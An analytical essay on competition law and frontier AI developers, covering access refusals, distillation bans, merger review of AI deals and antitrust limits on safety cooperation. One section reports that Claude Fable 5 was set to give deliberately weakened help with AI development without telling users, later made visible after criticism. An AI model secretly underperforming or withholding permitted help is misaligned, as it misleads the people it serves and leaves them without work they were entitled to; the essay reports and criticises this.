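A business that builds an application on one developer's model can usually switch to another's. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was a lead of roughly four months. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight models trail by some months.

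A start-up that lost access to Claude would therefore struggle to pass the *Bronner* test, which counts even an inconvenient product as a substitute. Models with similar average scores can differ greatly on particular tasks, and the start-up might need weeks to adapt its product to another model, but it could probably stay in business.

Losing access at short notice can still harm a company. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding software maker Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf complained publicly that it had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access.

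An American court might compare Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf with *Aspen Skiing*, since Anthropic ended an arrangement it had entered freely. But Anthropic had an ordinary business reason to put other customers first, and Windsurf could offer its users Google's Gemini instead. A duty to give reasonable notice would have solved most of the problem.

A developer can also keep supplying a competitor but charge a price that leaves the competitor no profit. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans through outside coding tools such as OpenCode, although those tools could still buy access at pay-per-use prices. Suppose a heavy user's requests cost $500 a month at those prices, while Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, with the same amount of use, for $200. A competing tool that matched the $200 price would lose $300 a month on that user, before counting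 salaries and other costs.

Zapata Sevilla notes in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* that an EU authority can challenge such a margin squeeze without showing that the model is indispensable. The authority must still show that the squeeze could exclude equally efficient competitors and that the developer is dominant. A case against Anthropic would probably fail on dominance today. In the United States, *linkLine* would normally protect the developer.

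Some customers worry that their supplier will become their competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, which many in the industry saw as a challenge to its partner Figma, a design software company. Figma's chief executive said publicly that Anthropic had not been consistently candid. 卜, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, writes that several founders concluded Anthropic might do the same to them and began turning to cheaper open-weight models. Their fear is understandable, but their ability to leave is good evidence that Anthropic lacks market power over them.

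### If one developer pulled far ahead

The answer could change if one developer gained a lead of, say, 28 points, or about two years at the recent pace. A company that summarises emails would manage with an older model, but a security company might not if its competitors used a model that found software flaws no other model could find. An authority would also find it easier to show that the leader was dominant.

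Even then, a customer relying on *Bronner* would have to show that another large company couldn't profitably build a substitute. The leader would point to Google, which has the money and the chips to try. The customer would have a stronger answer if the leader's models were speeding up their own development, because a competitor might then spend as much and still fall further behind.

A developer that sells access to outsiders might not be able to rely on *Bronner*. It built its programming interface for other companies to use, so under *Android Auto* a customer might only need to show that a refusal could harm competition. But a developer that kept its best model for its own researchers would have built it solely for its own use, so *Bronner* would apply in full. *Aspen Skiing* wouldn't help a rival either, because the developer would never have supplied anyone.

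If the developer used its secret model to design medicines, a drug company could argue that it needed access to the model to compete. But the company, knowing very little about the model, would have to prove that being refused access was likely to eliminate all competition in a particular market. The law on access might even encourage secrecy, since a developer takes on more duties by opening a model to customers than by hiding it.

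### Models for chosen partners

Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic also worked with the US government to launch Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

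The stated reason was serious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in testing, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. An attacker with that ability could strike before many businesses had installed the patch.

A restricted release can still distort competition. Suppose two companies sell software that protects hospitals' networks, and only one is a partner. The partner can use Mythos to find flaws months before its rival, and may win contracts that last for years. Fable is a poor substitute because its safeguards are designed to block some of the same work. If Anthropic were dominant, the excluded company could argue under *Android Auto* that the delay alone was enough to harm competition.

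Anthropic has since made its policy easier to defend. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through verification programmes. An excluded company now has a procedure to follow and can compare its treatment with others'. An authority could reasonably accept a first release to a few partners if the developer chose them for reasons related to the risk and opened applications once it had learned enough.

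Governments can cut off access too. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. By November it was again offering Fable to all users. A European business that had built its product on Fable would have gained little from a competition complaint in June, because Anthropic wasn't free to supply it.

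### Training on a model's answers

A developer can train its model on the answers of a better one. This technique, called distillation, is far cheaper than reaching the same level independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), 16 million answers would cost about $1.3 million at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. That is a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends on compute.

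The argument that forced sharing discourages investment is strongest against a right to copy a rival's model, because a developer with that right could wait for somebody else to pay for the next advance. A copy may also lack the original's safeguards.

However, developers' bans often go well beyond distillation. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the safety document for Fable 5, which says that "using Claude to develop competing models" already breaks the company's terms of service. Read literally, that would stop a competitor's engineer from asking Claude to fix a fault in the software that sorts the competitor's training data, even though the engineer would be paying for the help and copying nothing. A laptop maker that forbade customers to design laptops on its machines would have trouble defending the rule, and a competition authority should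 be similarly sceptical of the wider ban if the developer is dominant.

Anthropic calls the restriction standard across the industry, which would make it harder to find a substitute. An application maker refused by Anthropic can go to OpenAI, but a new model developer may face a similar ban there. The developer can use open-weight models instead, and some of their licences expressly allow distillation, as DeepSeek's did for its R1 model in January 2025. EU law can treat several companies as collectively dominant, but an authority would have to show that they act as one in the market, and similar contracts alone wouldn't prove that.

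In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for OpenAI, its largest competitor, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was normal in the industry, and complained that its own models remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. In 2023, Microsoft had similarly threatened to cut off search engines that used data licensed from Microsoft to train their own AI (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024).

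### The weights

No one is likely to obtain a frontier developer's weights through competition law. The recipient could run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and sell it to others, so a single order to hand over the weights could destroy much of the developer's business. Even in *Microsoft*, the Commission did not order the company to disclose the Windows source code. An order to sell access through a programming interface would usually solve the same competition problem with much less risk.

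Some customers have a legitimate reason to want more control. A hospital, for example, may not be allowed to send patients' records to a developer's own servers. But a cloud provider can host the model in a suitable data centre without handing over the weights, as Amazon already does for several developers. The developer could then withdraw access if the hospital turned out to have poor security, whereas it couldn't recall weights that had been handed over and stolen.

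### When is safety a good reason to refuse?

EU law lets a platform owner refuse access that would endanger the platform itself, but in *Hilti* the court warned dominant companies against taking it upon themselves to protect public safety. A frontier developer can make a stronger safety argument than Hilti, a nail-gun maker, because the law gives it some responsibility for safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. But the Act does not require them to refuse access to competitors.

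A developer that refuses access on safety grounds should produce the test results it had when it refused, and show what its model would add to the tools a criminal can already get. If three other companies sell models that can write the same attack in 40 minutes, refusing to sell one that takes 31 minutes protects very few people. The developer should also explain why this customer or this use is dangerous, and why milder measures wouldn't be enough.

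Staff at a competition authority can't easily judge whether a model would help someone make a virus, but they could ask a specialist body, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, to repeat the developer's tests. They have more experience investigating whether a company's stated reason is a pretext for shutting out a rival. They can read internal messages and check whether the developer discovered the danger before or after it learned that the customer was a competitor. They can also compare how the developer treats two customers who pose similar risks when only one of them competes with it. If the developer accepts nine in ten applications from hospitals and universities with ordinary security but rejects almost every software company with better security, it would need to explain the difference.

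Developers will often have mixed motives for refusing access, since they may sincerely fear misuse and also be pleased to see a competitor struggle. An authority would do better to ask whether the restriction goes further than the danger requires than to judge the motive. It would punish some sensible precautions if it insisted on a pure motive, and developers could easily satisfy it if any sincere fear were enough.

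A developer can often screen customers instead of refusing them access. It could check a customer's identity, security and intended use, give a decision within a month, and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. It could also monitor how customers use the model. With Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering businesses the option of immediate data deletion and began keeping their data for 30 days, which makes misuse easier to investigate.

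Supervision creates a competition problem, because a competitor's requests may reveal what it is building. 卜 reports that business customers feared Anthropic would use their data to develop competing products. Anthropic replied that its employees could not read the retained conversations and that it had promised not to train models on them. If a dominant developer had to supply its competitors, an independent monitor could hold the records and pass on only signs of misuse. This would cost much less than building another model.

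### Claude Fable 5 and AI researchers

The best test so far of safety as a reason to limit access began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page safety document that it would give deliberately weakened help with frontier AI development, such as building systems for training large models, without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

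AI researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Within about a day Anthropic apologised. It kept the limits but made them visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and programmers would see a reason for each refusal. No competition authority has announced a case about the limits.

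If a model developer in Paris had complained to the European Commission, its complaint would probably have failed on the first question, whether Anthropic was dominant. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than other frontier models, but OpenAI had roughly caught up by November, and a brief lead is weak evidence of dominance.

Suppose that Anthropic had kept a two-year lead and was dominant. Anthropic sells Fable to other companies, so the Paris developer could argue that it needn't prove the model indispensable, but it would have to show that the limits could delay its own product. The 0.03% figure wouldn't help Anthropic much, because very few customers build frontier models, and limits that affect so few requests could still block most of what a competitor needs. Anthropic could supply the help, since the limits existed to withhold it.

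The case would then depend on Anthropic's reasons. One was that its terms already banned customers from building competing models, which is a commercial reason. Another was that recent models can accelerate their own development. This is a real danger, but it also exists when Anthropic's researchers use Fable. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, objected that the company was keeping for itself a use it denied to others. Anthropic would need to show that its own precautions were better than the Paris developer's. It might well be able to show this against a careless start-up, but it couldn't assume that every developer was less careful than it was.

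Anthropic also cited national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a spokesperson in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* who said the company didn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips and erode an advantage held by "the U.S. and its allies". That concern could justify refusing access to a supplier to the Chinese army, but it gives little reason to refuse a company in Paris. Constantin (2026) observes in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic had aimed the limits at Chinese developers, but that the fiercest criticism came from researchers in the West.

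The secrecy would be particularly difficult to defend. A customer that doesn't know it has been refused help may spend weeks working from bad advice instead of buying help elsewhere. Anthropic could argue that hidden limits are harder to evade, but its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation were visible, according to the safety document quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

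The outcome would probably depend on Anthropic's verification programmes. If the company can check who should use Mythos for work on computer and biological viruses, it would struggle to explain why it can't check AI researchers. The Commission could order a similar programme for them and let Anthropic keep the limits for everyone who hadn't passed, so it wouldn't need to order unrestricted access.

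### The case for strict limits on forced access

Zapata Sevilla (2024) accepts that models may become essential to many businesses and that their developers may be tempted to exclude competitors, but still argues for a strict standard for requiring access, because large companies are competing to win the AI market. Microsoft used OpenAI's models to challenge Google in search, and Google added its own models to office software to challenge Microsoft. If authorities are too quick to make the winner share its models, the next challenger may not think competing is worth the investment.

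Zapata Sevilla argues that authorities must count technology giants' failures, such as Windows Phone and the social network Google Plus, when judging the common claim that these companies have already earned enough to pay for their research. Zapata Sevilla also doubts that new access regulations would be temporary, since telecoms regulation was still growing after more than 20 years of opening the market to competition. The article proposes that governments encourage voluntary licences instead, for instance with standard contracts.

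The proposed test relaxes the requirement that access be indispensable and focuses on the developer's justification for refusing it. As in *Aspen Skiing*, a court would look for objective signs that the developer intended to exclude rivals, such as giving up profitable sales now to weaken a competitor later. It would find an abuse only if excluding all competition were the sole explanation for the refusal.

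That would make the test too easy to pass, because almost any frontier developer can name a risk. Anthropic had several reasons for its limits on Fable 5, and any one of them might have been enough. The EU's Court of Justice also moved the other way in *Android Auto*, a few months after the article appeared. For now, the case for restraint is strong mainly because customers have alternatives. Zapata Sevilla agrees that the argument for forced access fails where customers have viable alternatives, and the benchmark results show that such alternatives exist.

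### Regulating models like railways

Narechania and Sitaraman want much stronger rules, set in advance. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares the AI industry to railways, electricity and telephone networks, which governments have long regulated because customers depend on a few suppliers. Under an equal-access duty, a model developer would have to serve other companies on the same published terms as its own applications. Regulators might also set its prices, while allowing it a reasonable return.

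The article's preferred remedy for many conflicts of interest is structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain businesses. The Hepburn Act of 1906, with one exception, stopped American railways from carrying goods produced by companies they had a stake in, so that they had no reason to favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly separate cloud computing from models and applications. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* also lists the option of keeping model developers out of related AI markets.

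Separation is easier to enforce than equal access. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in a forbidden business, while an equal-access rule requires it to examine prices, speed and quality, often after complaints from customers who are afraid of their supplier. A developer with no coding tool of its own would also have had less reason to disadvantage competing tools. But it would still compete with other model developers, so it would still have reason to ban them from training on its models' answers.

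It would also be hard to say where a model ends and an application begins. A model that can plan, write and test a program by itself already does most of what a coding tool does. Separating models from applications would presumably force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT, along with income that helps pay for training and feedback that helps improve its models. Separating clouds from models would split Google's AI lab from its data centres and lose some of the savings from integration. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that integrating chips and clouds has this kind of benefit, and they would leave those two together for now.

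Critics also say that AI is changing too fast to regulate this way. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's structure stays the same as the technology changes, because the high fixed costs remain. They warn that if governments wait until they fully understand the market, the winners will be powerful enough to block any rules. They also dispute that regulation would slow innovation, arguing that investors already avoid start-ups that a dominant platform could crush, and that equal-access and separation rules helped the early internet to flourish.

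Their claim of stability is more convincing for chips and clouds than for models. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek caught the American giants "flat footed" by matching or exceeding their performance with a fraction of the resources. Narechania and Sitaraman had argued that open models wouldn't solve the problem, partly because they still need chips and clouds from the same few companies. Open models do still depend on those companies, but that is a reason to regulate chips and clouds first. Price regulation for models looks especially premature. In June, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and by November the company was selling a better version for less.

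An equal-access duty for AI models would need safety rules that ordinary rail freight does not. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments could license everyone who uses a model, or make developers liable for harm so that they screen customers, though they accept that compliance costs might keep some newcomers out. American railways must carry even dangerous cargo such as chlorine, which can kill people if it leaks, provided the customer follows federal safety rules. A similar duty for models would stop developers from deciding which customers, possibly including competitors, are too dangerous to serve, but only if a regulator had written the rules first.

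## Can merger control stop concentration through deals?

A company that can't get access to a frontier model can try to buy all or part of its developer. Merger control lets an authority examine such a deal and block it or attach conditions before the buyer gains more power. But the authority can act only if the deal legally counts as a merger and is big enough, and many AI deals fail one of those tests.

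### What counts as a merger

In Britain, the CMA can review a deal that brings two businesses under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over the other company's policy. A holding of more than 25% of the votes usually gives this, and a smaller one can if it comes with board seats or other rights. The deal must also meet one of three size tests. The first requires the target to have UK turnover above £100 million. The second requires the two companies together to supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK, and the deal to increase their share. The third, in force since January 2025, requires one company to supply a third of a product and have UK turnover above £350 million, and the other to have some link to the UK.

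EU merger control applies only if the buyer gains lasting "decisive influence" over the target, such as the power to veto its business plan. American law covers any purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must usually notify US authorities of deals worth more than about $134 million, even if the target earns very little.

| Form of deal | Example | Why it may escape review |
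|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Meta's purchase of 49% of the data company Scale AI in 2025, without votes | The stake may not give control, and American notification rules count only voting shares |
| Investment tied to cloud spending | Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic | A promise to buy cloud services doesn't by itself transfer control |
| Exclusive supply | Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services, until January 2025 | The law usually treats it as an ordinary contract, which an authority can challenge only under other rules |
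| Hiring a team and licensing its technology | Microsoft's deal with the chatbot developer Inflection in 2024 | No shares change hands, and the original company still exists |
| Buying a company with little revenue | Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in 2024 | Turnover thresholds ignore the price and the technology |

An investment tied to cloud spending can cost the investor less than the amount invested. Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer that promises to spend $3 billion of it on the provider's cloud. If the chips cost $1.5 billion to run and would otherwise sit idle, the provider gives up $2.5 billion for shares that would cost anybody else $4 billion. The discount disappears if other customers would have rented the same chips for $3 billion. A cloud provider with spare capacity can therefore outbid ordinary investors. This is good for the developer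 but may leave the largest platforms owning part of every serious challenger.

### Four British cases

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back with Microsoft's support. It took almost 15 months to decide that it couldn't investigate further. The CMA believed Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the normal four-month deadline for challenging that had long passed. A move from material influence to control would have counted as a new merger, but the CMA found that Microsoft had not gained control. Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft had also given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services, which made OpenAI less dependent on it. The CMA warned that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

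The Inflection case set a more useful precedent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. The CMA decided that the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business, so it could review the deal even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection's shares. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and put little competitive pressure on Microsoft.

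In September 2024, the CMA decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size tests for a merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the threshold, then £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of any relevant product was under a quarter. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic would meet the turnover test today. If only 1% of its £24.5 billion turnover for the first nine months of 2026 came from the UK, that would be £245 million.

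In November 2024 the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's stake, about 14% in early 2025, came with no voting rights and no board seat.

Three of these four cases ended before the CMA assessed whether the deal harmed competition, so they are poor evidence that the partnerships were harmless, though the CMA didn't find harm either.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

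Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary takeover, so nobody disputes that it is a merger. Developers use the site to share open models, data and software. It has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion, which is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). Up to $1 billion of the price is for keeping employees.

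At that price, Nvidia must expect to gain from more than the site's own sales. An innocent explanation is that Nvidia sells most of the chips people need to run open models, so it benefits if a popular website helps those models spread.

The foreclosure theory is that Nvidia could use Hugging Face, which also works with competitors' chips, to favor its own. Nvidia could put models tuned for its chips at the top of the search results, or take longer to fix faults that affect AMD's. Developers would then find that models ran more smoothly on Nvidia's chips and buy more of them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) adds that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were becoming popular. That could help it design its next chips before competitors knew what customers wanted.

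Nvidia would have a financial incentive to do this. Suppose favouritism drove away half of Hugging Face's revenue, or $75 million a year. Nvidia keeps more than 70% of its revenue after production costs, so it could make up the loss with about $107 million of extra chip sales, less than 0.1% of its annual sales. But if many developers left, Nvidia would also lose most of what it paid for, so it would do better with favouritism too subtle for them to notice.

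Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that "Nvidia compute will not be required to build on or deploy through the platform". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports a further assurance that Hugging Face won't favour Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. Only the second promise would stop Nvidia from ranking its own chips first, and a public statement is harder to enforce than a condition of approval. As a condition, an authority could require Nvidia to publish how the site ranks models, fix faults equally quickly for every chipmaker, and keep data about rivals' chips away from its own sales and design teams. Someone would then have to monitor Nvidia's compliance for years.

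Past cases support both sides. The European Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a similar website for software, without conditions in 2018, because developers would have left if Microsoft had made the site less open. Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after British and American authorities objected. Nvidia's competitors depended on Arm's designs, whereas anyone can copy an open model to another website. But Nvidia is stronger in AI chips than Microsoft was in cloud computing in 2018, so it has more to gain from running the site in its own favour.

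The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. The department is also reportedly examining whether Nvidia arranged its $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection. In early December, Nvidia still expected to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

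### Why Brussels may not be able to review it

Nvidia doesn't automatically need EU approval for a deal with Hugging Face. Under the main EU test, at least two of the companies in a deal must each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is lower than that. A second test lowers the threshold to €100 million each but also requires substantial sales in at least three member states. To reach €100 million, Hugging Face would need to make more than three quarters of its sales in the EU.

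Bologa reports that EU officials are nevertheless scrutinising Nvidia's promise of neutrality, and that ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate. The groups fear that Europe could escape its dependence on a few companies' models but become more dependent on Nvidia's chips.

The Commission could still get the case through Article 22 of the EU's merger rules, which lets member states refer deals to it. But in a September 2024 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal itself. Some countries, including Italy, have since relied on "call-in" powers, which let them review particular deals below their usual thresholds.

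Italy called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips, and referred it to the European Commission. The law firm Weil describes this as the first referral the Commission accepted after the Illumina judgment. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia still sued the following month, arguing that the Commission should never have reviewed a deal below both EU and national thresholds, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nvidia filed suit challenging EC's investigation of Run:ai Labs acquisition*.

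The EU's General Court heard the case (T-15/25, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026)) in March 2026 and is due to rule on 16 December. The judgment will decide whether a country can use a call-in power to refer a deal to the Commission when no fixed threshold covers it, but it won't undo the purchase. If the Commission wins, Italy could probably refer a deal involving Hugging Face in the same way. If Nvidia wins, the Commission would lose its easiest way to review deals involving small but important AI companies, at least until any appeal.

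Nvidia may face several national reviews of the Hugging Face deal even if it defeats the Commission in court. Germany and Austria can review expensive takeovers of companies with low turnover, as long as the target does significant business there. Either country could examine the deal under its ordinary law or refer it to the Commission. Under the 2023 *Towercast* ruling, national authorities can also challenge a completed takeover as an abuse if the buyer was already dominant. The CMA could probably review the deal under its newest size test, because Nvidia has a large share of the AI chip market.

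### What companies with strategic market status must report

Notifying the CMA of a merger is normally voluntary, so the CMA can miss deals or learn about them late. But companies with strategic market status must report a purchase before completing it if it would take their holding in another company to 15% or more of the shares or votes, or above 25% or 50%. The rule applies only if the deal is worth at least £25 million and the target does business in the UK or supplies customers there. A similar rule covers joint ventures.

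The CMA has five working days to check that the report is complete. The company must then wait another five working days before it can close the deal, which gives the CMA time to order a pause. The duty to report applies to the company's whole group, so Google must report a qualifying AI purchase even though its designations are for search and mobile platforms. The CMA can review a reported deal only if it shows that the deal meets the usual tests for control and size.

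Companies would not have to report many AI deals. Google's 14% stake in Anthropic was just under the first reporting threshold. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of the coding company Windsurf and hire its chief executive. A deal like that would not trigger a report because Google bought no shares. Amazon and Nvidia don't have to report deals because they don't have strategic market status, and Microsoft won't have to unless the CMA confirms its designation. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned digital takeovers of any size, but Nvidia isn't a gatekeeper.

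### Do partnerships help developers or control them?

These gaps matter less if the partnerships are good for competition, as Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. In Barnett's view, the partnerships divide labour efficiently, with platforms supplying money and data centres and developers supplying ideas. Venture capitalists may not risk billions on a company with no proven business, and such a company can't easily sell shares to the public. Microsoft's backing helped OpenAI overtake Google, which had invented much of the underlying technology. Without that backing, OpenAI might still be an obscure start-up. If authorities blocked such partnerships, the platforms might be the only companies able to afford to develop frontier models.

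Barnett also doubts that a platform gains much by extending its power from one layer to the next. Suppose a customer will pay $100 for an AI service, and the developer's costs are $40. A company with a monopoly on computing power can already charge the developer $60. If it bought the developer, it would collect the customer's $100 but pay the $40 itself, leaving the same $60. Barnett accepts an important exception for a business that might grow to challenge the monopoly. Microsoft's campaign against Netscape in the 1990s is the standard example, because Netscape's web browser could have made Windows less important.

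The exception fits AI fairly well, because people use ChatGPT instead of Google's search engine, and AI agents may one day replace some of Microsoft's office software. A platform that owns part of such a developer, supplies its chips and knows its plans could try to steer it away from competing with the platform's most profitable products.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They had used the agency's legal powers to obtain the contracts. The cloud providers had received large financial stakes, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit whom the developer worked with. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get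 chips and engineers, make it expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud providers sensitive information about future models. They did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal. Two of the five commissioners objected to the discussion of possible harms.

Barnett replies that the contracts have become less restrictive. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI in January 2025 and its right to match other providers' offers that October. OpenAI has supplied ChatGPT to Apple and has reportedly undercut Microsoft when selling AI to businesses. Anthropic has taken money from both Amazon and Google.

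This is good evidence that the developers have bargaining power today. It is weaker evidence that authorities should have left the deals alone, because Microsoft loosened its hold while the CMA and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating. Microsoft also gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while under scrutiny. The investigations may have made little difference, though, because OpenAI needed more chips than Microsoft could supply and so had its own reason to demand change. Internal emails about the negotiations would help settle this.

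Barnett also counts 648 investments by 13 large technology companies in AI businesses between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly in applications and tools, where one company is unlikely to dominate. But in this tally, a small stake in a legal app counts the same as Microsoft's commitment of about $13 billion to OpenAI. Very few independent companies have reached the frontier, and the two most successful both depended on large cloud providers for money.

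Authorities would learn more from what developers do after taking the money. If Anthropic releases each model on Microsoft's cloud on the same day and at the same price as on Amazon's, Amazon's stake probably isn't shutting out Microsoft. If a developer delays a product after its investor objects, or the investor copies a feature it learned about in confidence, the case for intervention is much stronger. Authorities could also look at developers that turned the platforms down. xAI reached the frontier without an investment from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which suggests that a platform's money isn't always necessary, although few founders can raise billions as easily as Elon Musk.

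## Does competition law prevent AI developers from cooperating on safety?

Besides controlling mergers, competition law limits what separate companies can agree to do, especially if they compete. OpenAI and Anthropic can almost certainly warn each other lawfully about a dangerous fault in their models. But if they agreed to delay releasing their next models by six months, customers could sue them, even if the delay prevented a disaster.

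In September 2026, leaders of four frontier developers publicly supported slowing AI progress. Within a week, customers filed a class action over those statements.

### When an agreement between competitors is illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as automatically illegal (illegal "per se"). The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much.

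Agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so judges could not make an exception for an industry that considered it dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since most victims of a catastrophe would never have dealt with them. Few company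 lawyers would want to rely on that.

European law is more flexible. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is plainly harmful, an authority doesn't have to prove effects. Companies can still escape the ban if they show that their agreement meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions must be indispensable, and substantial competition must remain. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains nearly the same ban and the same exemption.

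The condition about consumers would be difficult for a safety agreement to meet. Suppose a six-month slowdown delays improvements worth $5 a month to each of 100 million subscribers, which costs them $3 billion in all. It also cuts the chance of a cyberattack that would do $500 billion of damage by one percentage point, which saves an expected $5 billion. Society as a whole gains, but if subscribers would have suffered only a tenth of the damage, they gain $0.5 billion and lose $3 billion.

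The European Commission generally looks for benefits that make up for the loss to the customers affected, and a slowdown agreed between AI developers would probably fail that test. The CMA has made an exception for agreements to fight climate change, for which it counts the benefits to everyone in the UK. It would have to extend that exception to safety agreements before AI developers could rely on it.

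### Five kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What lowers the risk | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Technical facts about past events | Future prices, release dates or training plans |
| Joint safety research | Low to moderate | Freedom to use the results at once and to do separate research | Limits on how far or how fast each developer can go |
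| Common testing standards | Moderate | Open meetings and optional adoption | Tests that shut out newcomers for reasons unrelated to safety |
| Agreed release conditions | High | A specific danger and a measurable test | A vague condition or a common release date |
| Joint slowdown | Very high | A law that requires it | Deadlines and penalties that the developers agree among themselves |

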